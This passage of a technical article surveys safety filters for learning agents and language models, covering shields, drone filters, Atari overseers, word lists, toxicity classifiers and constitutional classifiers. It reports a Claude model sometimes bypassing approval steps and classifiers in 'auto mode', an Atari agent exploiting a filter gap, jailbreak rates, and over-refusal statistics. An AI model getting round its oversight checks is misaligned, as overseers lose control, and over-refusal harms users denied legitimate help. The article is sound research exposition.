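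Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) relax some of these assumptions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They build shields for agents that can't observe the full state. The shield tracks every state the system might be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Designers need to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely each one is.

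The proof also depends on the list of failure states being complete. If a delivery robot's designers define failure only as a collision, the filter will allow the robot to block a fire exit, and training will favor blocking it if that saves time.

### Snake players without their shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a policy can learn to be safe from training with a shield. They used a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake through a maze. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own color first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes.

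Calculating a shield for every possible position would take too long, so the shield for the snake game worked during play. While the snake moved along a corridor, the software calculated the risk of a collision for each turn at the next crossing. The calculation always took less than a second when it looked up to 17 steps ahead. Beyond that, the time grew exponentially, reaching more than 10 seconds on average for close to 30 steps.

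The researchers trained neural networks for 270,000 steps, some with a strict shield that blocked any turn with a collision risk above 1 percent and some with a lenient one that blocked only turns with a risk above 50 percent. A plain shield doesn't penalize the policy for choosing a blocked turn, so in some versions they subtracted 100 points for each blocked action, the same penalty as for losing the game.

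During training, every shielded version earned more reward than the unshielded one. The researchers then had each policy play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one. For an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks and cut off its opponent, the results were:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
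| Strict shield, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

When the agents ran without a shield, the one trained without a shield did best and had the fewest collisions. The penalty helped, but it didn't eliminate the difference. Results were similar for a more cautious agent that earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, though the strict shield with penalties reduced its collisions considerably.

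Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to turns that could lead to a collision several steps later, rather than to the move that caused the crash. The shielded agents may also have lacked practice at escaping from danger.

The results in the last column of the table support using a shield. With the strict shield on, the agent never lost through a collision; it lost only when its opponent finished its apples first. All four policies won more games with the shield than without it. Their results in that column differ by about as much as chance would produce, so it hardly mattered how a policy had been trained as long as the shield was on during play.

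Carr and colleagues report a more hopeful result. They switched off the shield gradually, and their agents stayed safe afterwards. The gradual change may explain the difference, because an agent that is still learning can adjust as it starts to experience the consequences of its own choices. They recommend phasing out the shield mainly when it is too cautious, so that entering some of the states it forbids would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

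### Repeated overrides

A filter can keep a system safe and still make it behave badly. Suppose a drone's policy steers toward a point just beyond a boundary. Each time the filter turns the drone back, the policy steers toward the point again. Engineers call this chattering. The drone never crosses the boundary, but it jerks back and forth, wastes energy and follows its path poorly.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied chattering with the Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had to fly a figure eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a policy that followed it exactly would keep triggering the filter. At each step, the filter predicted the drone's motion up to 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change to the proposed action that would keep a safe path available.

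The researchers compared policies that met the filter only after training with policies that trained under it. For the second group, they made three changes to training. The filter corrected every action, each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path, and the policy lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction:

$$
r^{\alpha}=r-\alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}}-u_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2.
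$$

Here $u$ is the control signal and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Larger corrections receive larger penalties, so the policy can learn from getting closer to safety even before its proposals are safe.

In simulation, this training raised the return with the filter on by up to 7.3 percent, compared with policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. It also reduced chattering, measured by how sharply the control signal changed, by up to 75 percent. Training without a filter but with a fixed penalty for crossing the limits removed most of the difference. Compared with the best of these penalty-trained policies on each measure, the new training raised return by only 2.0 percent and reduced chattering by 7.8 percent.

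The filter also made training much safer. Policies broke the limits in 0.22 percent of training steps with the filter, and in 67.0 to 82.8 percent in two versions without it. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it could find no other solution. Each training step took five times as long, but the policies needed fewer steps to reach a good score.

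The benefit of training with a filter depends heavily on the alternative. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return by up to 20 percent and cut chattering by up to 35 percent compared with training without a filter or penalty. Compared with training with a fixed penalty, it raised the return by at most 1.5 percent and made chattering 7 percent worse.

The real flights also show how designers may have to weaken a guarantee in practice. The filter needs an upper limit on its prediction error. The researchers measured errors as large as 0.1267, but set the limit at 0.0515 because there were many outliers. A filter designed for the largest error would have been more cautious and might have interfered more often.

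When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter from the simulated drone, every policy broke the limits, including those that had been penalized for each correction. Larger penalties reduced violations but didn't eliminate them.

### Many proposals, one action

Safety filters can also slow learning through action aliasing, which happens when a filter replaces many different proposed actions with the same executed action. Markgraf and colleagues analyze action aliasing in filters that execute the safe action closest to the proposed one.

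Suppose a policy proposes a number, the filter lowers anything above 1 to 1, and the reward for executing $u$ is $-(u-0.5)^2$, which is highest at 0.5. If the policy proposes 5, the filter executes 1 and the reward is −0.25. Proposing 4 or 6 gives the same reward, so an algorithm that compares nearby proposals can't tell which way to move. The policy can stay at 5 forever, even though proposing 0.5 would earn 0.

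A penalty for the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the missing information. If the policy proposes $u$ and the executed action is 1, a penalty of $(u-1)^2$ means that proposing 5 loses 16 points and proposing 4 loses 9, so training pushes the policy down toward 1. Once the proposed action is below 1, the penalty disappears and the ordinary reward leads the policy to 0.5.

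With two or more control signals, the filter removes only part of the information about the proposed action. If the safe region has a flat edge, unsafe proposals that differ only in their distance from the edge produce the same action, but those that differ along the edge still produce different actions. At a corner, many proposals can produce the same action whichever way they differ, so the policy can get stuck there.

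The form of the problem depends on whether designers treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. If the filter is part of the environment, a second network, called the critic, estimates the return for each proposal, and the policy moves in the direction that raises the estimate. A perfectly accurate critic would give the same estimate for all proposals that lead to the same action. Real critics are usually imperfect, and their errors can leave a slope for the policy to follow. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates how the executed action changes with the proposal. That change is exactly zero when the proposal moves directly toward or away from the edge of the safe region, however accurate the critic is.

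This difference matters for algorithms whose policies always give the same action in the same state. Markgraf and colleagues tested one, TD3, on a simulated drone that had to keep its balance. The average return was −49.4 with the filter in the environment and −66.3 with the filter in the policy. They also prove that the two designs produce identical updates for another common kind of algorithm, which learns a value for each state and chooses its actions partly at random.

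In the first design, a penalty for corrections cut overrides in the drone task from 194 to 46 per episode and raised the return to −42.8. In principle, such a penalty doesn't change the best achievable return, because a policy can avoid it by proposing safe actions. But in a navigation task where the shortest route ran close to obstacles, the largest penalty lowered one algorithm's return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised overrides from 57 to 100 per episode. Designers therefore have to test the size of the penalty on their own task.

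### How the theorem fits the failures

The theorem covers a perfect filter that stays on, and the Snake and drone experiments each departed from at least one of those conditions. In the cliff example, "left" and "forward" are equally good proposals as long as the filter replaces one with the other. An agent can therefore follow an optimal policy while the filter is on and walk off the cliff once it is removed. Similarly, the Snake agents collided more often because their training gave them too little incentive to avoid moves that the filter would block.

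Chattering doesn't contradict the theorem either. The drone policies that chattered most had trained without the filter, so they had learned the best behavior for a different environment. Training with the filter on can correct this, but the theorem describes where learning ends up, not how long it takes. Action aliasing can make learning very slow or stop a practical algorithm before it reaches that point.

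An imperfect filter can be too strict or too lenient. Könighofer and colleagues found that the cautious Snake agent did slightly worse in training under the strict shield than under the lenient one. The strict shield kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, and its opponent sometimes finished first.

Leniency is more dangerous because the maximum in the proof's equation covers every proposal, including any unsafe action that the filter fails to block. As with a blocklist, a single gap is enough to cause unsafe behavior if the missed action earns more than the best safe one, as it did in Road Runner.

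## Classifiers and word lists that screen behavior

A shield needs an exact definition of the bad outcome, and many harms don't have one. No formula separates an insult from a joke, or a chemistry lesson from help with a weapon. For these harms, developers write a list of suspicious words or train a classifier on human-labeled examples. Both filters let some bad outputs through and block some good ones, and their error rates can change when the policy they screen changes.

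### What a 99 percent catch rate means

Suppose 1 percent of a system's outputs are bad, and a filter blocks 99 percent of the bad ones and passes 98 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, the results are:

| Output | Passed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 9,702 | 198 |
| Bad | 1 | 99 |

If 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and a filter blocks 99 percent of the bad outputs and 2 percent of the good ones, users receive 9,703 outputs, of which one is bad. The bad share falls from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent, but two thirds of the blocked outputs are good, because there are 99 times as many good outputs as bad ones. If only one output in 10,000 were bad, 99.5 percent of the outputs blocked by a filter with the same error rates would be good.

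Blocking mostly good outputs may still be justified. If a bad output does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a good one, the filter should block any output with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being bad. Blocking 1,000 outputs of which 998 are good would then prevent about twice as much damage as it caused.

A filter that catches 99 percent of bad outputs offers less protection when a system produces many of them. If the filter has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the filter would have to catch about 99.95 percent of bad outputs.

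A classifier that misses one bad output tends to miss others like it, so its errors are rarely independent. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of bad output, and a filter always catches 99 of them and never catches the last, which gives it a catch rate of 99 percent. A system that produces a different kind on each attempt will get through within 100 attempts, even though a system that keeps repeating one of the 99 kinds never will.

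### Why a measured catch rate goes out of date

Let $q_k$ be the share of bad outputs that belong to kind $k$, and let $c_k$ be the chance that the filter catches that kind. The overall catch rate is

$$
C=\sum_k q_k c_k.
$$

A test measures the overall catch rate $C$ for the mix of bad outputs that the policy produced at the time. This rate depends on $c_k$, the fraction of bad outputs of kind $k$ that the filter catches, and $q_k$, the share of the policy's bad outputs that are of that kind. Training the policy can change $q_k$ and so lower $C$, even if the filter stays the same.

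Suppose the filter in the first example catches every bad output except kind B, which makes up 1 percent of the bad ones. The developers then train the policy to imitate only the outputs that pass. If this works perfectly, B is the only kind of bad output the policy still produces, and the filter's catch rate falls from 99 percent to zero. Users are no worse off yet, because about one in 10,000 of the outputs they see is bad, as before.

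The outcome is much worse if training also rewards B more than good outputs. If each round of training doubles the odds of B relative to a good output, B will make up about 10 percent of outputs after 10 rounds and 93 percent after 17. Meanwhile, the number of blocked outputs will have fallen from 297 in 10,000 to zero. The developers could mistake this drop for an improvement in the policy's behavior.

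Reviewers can only tell the difference by checking outputs that pass the screen, which takes a lot of work when bad ones are rare. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 of these outputs is bad, they would have to check a random sample of about 30,000 and find nothing wrong.

### Three Atari games and a learned overseer

In their 2017 experiment, Saunders and colleagues trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate a human overseer. They warned that, unlike in an ordinary classification task, the mix of situations and actions it classified would shift as the game-playing program learned. They suggested bringing the human overseer back to label new examples when that happened.

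The researchers wanted a program to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because a program has to try a harmful action, or one like it, before it can learn to avoid it. Companies testing self-driving cars had a similar problem and dealt with it by having a human driver ready to take over.

The experiments used three Atari games, each with one forbidden outcome. In Pong, the program must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on Level 1. Even a person who isn't good at the game could prevent any of these by changing the program's move at the last moment.

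Two of the researchers acted as overseers, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

Without oversight, programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also worked on programs it had not been trained with, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, which it stopped every time. The rule in Pong depends only on where the paddle is, so programs could reach few situations that were unfamiliar to the Blocker.

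Road Runner was harder because the bird can die in many places and ways. The death rate spiked a few times before the program found its trick in the top right-hand corner. The program scored badly during those spikes, so they were probably ordinary mistakes by the Blocker rather than earlier versions of the trick.

Even with corrected labels, the Blocker let through about one death every 10,000 frames. That rate was 50 times lower than with no oversight, but the researchers had been aiming for zero deaths.

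### Penalties without blocking

Penalties alone made catastrophes less frequent but did not eliminate them in any of the three games, even though an overseer had blocked them at first. Space Invaders was a weaker test because the learning method capped every reward or penalty at one point.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong program attempted a forbidden move while the Blocker was stopping it:

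| Program | Attempts per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, some randomness in its moves | 0.012 |
| Still learning, always makes its top-ranked move | 0.079 |
| No longer learning, some randomness | 0.003 |
| No longer learning, always makes its top-ranked move | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the program was still learning did not help, which suggested that the main cause was forgetting, not random moves. A program trained only with penalties causes a real catastrophe each time it has to relearn what to avoid, whereas a working Blocker prevents it.

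### The cost of labeling

The Blocker needed examples of catastrophes, and the researchers estimated the human time required with the formula

$$
C_{\text{time}}=t\times\rho\times N,
$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about four hours.

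The total was so low because an untrained program attempts forbidden moves constantly. Once the program had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a program that behaved this well from the start would have taken 110 days. Training a filter therefore takes longer when the policy it screens is already well behaved. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms that programs take a long time to reach, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

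One suggested solution is to use a program that deliberately seeks out catastrophes early, so that the overseer spends less time watching safe play. Another is to call the overseer back only when the program is about to enter an unfamiliar area, but the software that decides when to call would then have to recognize every new danger.

### Word lists and the text they remove

A word list needs no training examples, but it can't take context into account. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the list used to filter C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. To remove offensive text, C4's creators deleted every page that contained any listed word. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

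Only 31 percent of a sample of 100,000 deleted pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. The researchers read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 percent of the pages with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage.

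The list also removed some dialects much more than others. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model trained on tweets, and found these deletion rates:

| Estimated dialect | Pages deleted |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07 percent of the remaining pages were in African American English. The deletion rates imply a share of only about 0.11 percent before filtering, so the list made an existing shortage worse. The researchers recommend against using word lists to build such collections, partly because people can write hateful text without any listed word.

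C4's list filtered training data rather than a trained model's outputs, so it is not strictly a safety layer. But if it screened a chatbot's answers, it would block a medical explanation for the same reason that it deleted a medical page.

### Learned toxicity filters

A classifier can use context, but it also learns the biases in its training examples. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. One trained it further on text labeled as nontoxic, and two steered it away from toxic words as it wrote. The fourth, an output filter, generated ten continuations of a text and returned the one a classifier rated least toxic.

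The researchers measured the modified models' perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method had adjustable strength. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English with the original model, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest steering setting.

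People who compared the models' writing found that all four methods made it less toxic. But its quality was lower after prompts in African American English than after White-aligned prompts, and the modified models were especially likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues trace the misclassification of harmless text as toxic to the labeled training data. Many toxic comments target minorities, so words for those groups often appear in toxic examples. Labelers who don't know African American English also sometimes mistake harmless sentences for toxic ones. Words such as "gay" therefore become proxies for toxicity, and a classifier that uses them can match its labels better while flagging ordinary conversation as abuse.

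In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that a toxicity score also becomes less informative after developers have worked to lower it. They filtered a model's training data and outputs, steered its writing, and combined these methods. They scored the results with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. With harmless prompts, the original model had a 44 percent chance of producing at least one text in 25 tries that Perspective rated toxic. An output filter reduced this to 5 percent, and adding strict filtering of the training data reduced it to 1 percent.

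Human ratings also improved, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after the strongest methods, Perspective still rated some texts as very likely toxic, and people judged most of these harmless. The model with the most heavily filtered training data produced some texts with toxicity scores above 0.5, and 30.2 percent of them contained the word "gay". Once the model wrote little toxic text, most of the texts the classifier flagged were false alarms, as in the filter arithmetic. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering the scores further would make the text less toxic to human readers.

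The strictest training filter kept 22 percent of the original documents. A model trained on those documents predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third of its size trained without the filter. Its predictions worsened more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for African American English than for White-aligned English.

Output filters can do similar damage without it showing up in this kind of test. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it can't raise a model's average prediction loss by more than

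$$
\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}
$$

per token, where a token is a word or part of a word and $n$ is the length of the text. Suppose a filter rejects 99 percent of texts that mention actresses. No text becomes less than a hundredth as likely as before, so for texts of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most $\ln(100)/100$, or about 0.046. The original model's loss on text about female actors was 3.414, so this is an increase of little more than 1 percent, even though the filter has removed nearly everything about them. Developers therefore have to count what a filter rejects for each group, because a small change in average loss doesn't rule out a severe bias.

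### Constitutional classifiers

Newer filters use language models that are much better at judging context. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, trains its "constitutional classifiers" on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

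Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent. But it was expensive to run and refused some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the new version, says that these costs made the first version less practical to deploy. The new version greatly reduced both:

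| Measure | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless queries wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The new version's refusal rate comes from a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the cost is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The new version wrongly refuses about 500 of every million harmless queries, down from 3,800.

Most of the reduction in compute comes from checking in two stages. A probe checks every exchange using numbers that Claude already computes as it works, so it adds little compute. Exchanges that look suspicious go to a classifier that uses more compute and assesses the question and answer together. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

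If the probe flags 2 percent of harmless exchanges and the second stage refuses 2.5 percent of those, the system refuses only 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges. If the second check uses half as much compute as writing the answer, it adds only about 1 percent to the total, because so few exchanges need it. But a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently catches 99 percent of harmful exchanges, the two together catch only about 98 percent. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging, even if that sends more harmless exchanges to the second.

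In 1,700 hours of testing, people made 198,000 attempts to break the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. This is strong evidence that the system resists the kinds of attack those testers tried, but the catch rate could fall if attackers came up with new kinds.

### Who gets the wrongful refusals

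An average refusal rate can hide much higher rates for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version of the system, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05 percent of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers usually made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers attribute the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry.

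Developers sometimes choose to block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable Claude model. The company used an unusually large margin for cybersecurity too. Later that month it added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

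Most users rarely ran into these filters. According to Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95 percent of sessions had no switch to another model. The 0.05 percent refusal rate is per query, and a session can include many queries, so the two figures aren't comparable. Even at that rate, about 5 percent of sessions with 100 queries would contain at least one wrongful refusal.

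The safeguards affected scientists far more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which they lowered Fable 5's accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that its safeguards sent to another model. The overall pass rate was 22.0 percent, which implies that the safeguards redirected about 15 percent of the tasks.

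Anthropic then rewrote the biology rules with help from experts and retrained the classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in testing. Switches fell mainly for everyday health questions, education and clinical work, while requests in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model. For the next model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its programming tool should see about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, rather than from better classification.

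The policy itself can also get past a filter, as it did in Road Runner. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's underlying model could still sometimes bypass approval steps and the classifiers used in its "auto mode". The refusal rates above don't measure how often this happens, because they concern only people's requests.

### A theoretical limit on filtering

Better classifiers reduce errors, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models can't be made safe by any efficient external filter. Their main theorem, which concerns filters that check prompts, shows that some models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

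The theorem assumes that the filter's developers can test the model but that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It also requires many different innocent prompts and a filter that accepts nearly all of them, since otherwise a filter could succeed by blocking everything. Ball and colleagues think it is realistic to assume that the filter is weaker than the model, because people could use a trustworthy filter in place of the model if it were just as capable.

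Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient output filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies when harm is hard to recognize from the output alone, since otherwise an output filter is easy to build.

These results depend on unproven assumptions from cryptography. The main theorem and the one about outputs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but take everyone else a set amount of time to solve, however many computers they use. Two further theorems, about models that cooperate with a malicious user, apply even to filters more powerful than the model. They assume only that public-key encryption or one-way functions exist, the latter being functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

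In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The result doesn't refute the assumptions that Ball and colleagues need, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far too slow to break encryption. The best published methods for factoring large numbers were already like this. A practical method for solving every problem whose answers are easy to check would break one-way functions and public-key encryption. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December.

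Ball and colleagues built their main proof on a puzzle related to RSA encryption, which a large quantum computer could break. They note that newer puzzles rely on a version of a lattice problem that researchers expected to resist quantum computers. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic published a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. It covers only some lattices with extra structure, and a panel of cryptographers found that it doesn't break the US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. But in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the panel says it expects the attack to improve. The algorithm doesn't help a filter on an ordinary computer, though it makes the long-term security of lattice-based puzzles somewhat less certain.

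Unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use, which The Record reported in December in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, raise a more immediate doubt. If they include a much faster way to factor large numbers, the puzzle in the main proof would fail. The theorem could still hold with a different puzzle, and the puzzle that needs only one-way functions would still work as long as any such function remained secure. The published results do not refute the assumptions, but nobody can assess the unpublished results without the details.

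Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in the proofs are artificial, and the theorems don't show that current models behave this way. But the researchers argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in the Ethereum cryptocurrency system that had seemed like a theoretical edge case.

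The main theorem also doesn't cover filters with access to a model's internal workings, such as the probe in Anthropic's new system. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires some such access, but they don't prove that it is enough.

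## When to retrain instead of adding a layer

When developers can't make a filter reliable enough, they can retrain the policy itself with new data, rewards or constraints. Retraining takes longer than adding a layer, and it can fail in its own ways. In 2026, OpenAI had to do both because its models kept mentioning goblins, a fairly harmless problem.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins began and spread. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 percent. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures rose much more with GPT-5.4.

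ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language, produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then compared the model's outputs with and without the creature words on the same training tasks. In 76.2 percent of the data sets in the audit, one reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

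Training applied that reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but goblins became more common without those instructions too, by nearly the same proportion. This may be partly because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. If some of the rewarded outputs contain a tic, training on them can make it more common everywhere. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

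OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. If its users switched to other personalities, this should have removed about two thirds of the mentions of goblins, but the habit remained in responses written without that personality. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt that Codex, its programming tool, gives the model before each user's request.

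An instruction is a weaker layer than a hard filter because it only makes a word less likely, while a program that deletes every sentence containing "goblin" works whatever the model writes. Users can also remove the instruction with a command that OpenAI published. A hard filter would have had the usual drawbacks of a word list, such as missing mentions of raccoons unless somebody had listed the word.

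For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. The filtering needed some judgment, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI gave no figures for how well the instruction or the new training worked. But while the reward remained, each new model could learn the habit again and need another instruction.

### Training with a filter, then removing it

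Retraining can also build a filter's rule into the policy. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this for a humanoid robot. They wanted it to run without a filter because its computing power is limited and its noisy sensors give a filter unreliable information. They trained the policy in simulation, where positions are exact, using both a filter and a reward based on the same rule.

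The rule uses a control barrier function, written $h(q)$, which is positive when the robot's position $q$ is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For an obstacle, $h$ is the distance between the robot and the obstacle's surface. The filter allows a velocity $v$ only if

$$
\nabla h(q)\cdot v \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(q).
$$

The left side is the rate at which the distance grows, so the robot may approach an obstacle no faster than $\alpha$ times the remaining distance. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a robot half a meter away may approach at up to 1 meter per second, and one 5 centimeters away at up to 0.1 meters per second. When the policy outputs a forbidden velocity, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted one, $v_{\text{safe}}$.

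The added reward is

$$
r=\min\bigl(\nabla h(q)\cdot v+\alpha h(q),\,0\bigr)+\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1,
$$

where $v$ is the velocity that the policy proposed and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the second part grows. Suppose the robot half a meter away proposes to approach at 1.5 meters per second, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The filter slows it to 1, and the policy loses about 1.13 points before weighting. Proposing 1.2 would lose about 0.35, and proposing 1 would lose nothing. Each step toward the permitted speed therefore pays off, even though the filter makes the robot move identically in all three cases.

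Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a simpler task, in which a simulated robot crosses an arena to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates in 1,000 random arenas:

| Used in training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
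| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained with neither the filter nor the reward, much like the shield-trained Snake agents. Adding the reward during training fixed most of this, while the flat penalties in Snake helped less. The penalty in *CBF-RL* is immediate and shrinks as the proposed action gets safer, which probably makes it easier to learn from.

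The task may matter as much. The drone policies that still broke the limits without their filter had to follow a path that left the permitted area, so they could not track it well without breaking the limits. In the arena, the robot could reach its goal safely, and collisions already reduced its reward.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the reward. The gap between 92.7 and 91.9 percent is small enough to be chance. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The policy trained with both the reward and the filter then succeeded in 91.7 percent of arenas, compared with 87.6 percent for the policy trained with the reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

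On the real humanoid, the policy trained with *CBF-RL* steered around obstacles even when the commands it received would have driven it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimeters high, which a policy trained without the method could not do. But the mathematical guarantee covers only motion under the filter. In the arena, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 percent.

### Fairness constraints and the missing attribute

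Developers can also retrain a predictor to treat groups more equally. They add a constraint to training, such as a limit on the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates, and look for the most accurate model that meets it. They need to know each person's sex to measure the gap during training, but the finished model doesn't need it as an input. This appeals to companies that aren't allowed to use sex in their decisions.

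*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) argues that a model constrained to equalize hiring rates without using sex as an input still uses it indirectly, through related features. In the paper's invented hiring data, men average 11 years of experience and women 5, past employers hired on experience alone, and women tend to have longer hair. A constrained model nearly equalized the hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

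A small example shows what this costs. Let $A$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, with half the applicants in each group. Suppose a person's suitability equals their experience score $X$, and let $Z$ be a score for hair length:

$$
X=-2A+\text{noise}, \qquad Z=2A+\text{noise},
$$

where the two noises are independent and each has a variance of 1. Suppose the model is a weighted sum, $aX+bZ$, and has to give men and women the same average prediction. The difference between their averages is $-2a+2b$, so $b$ must equal $a$, and hair has to count as much as experience. The most accurate model of this kind predicts $(X+Z)/2$ plus a constant, with a mean squared error of 1.5. If the model could use sex directly, it could add 2 points to every woman's experience score. The averages would again be equal, the error would be only 1, and within each sex the most experienced applicants would still come first.

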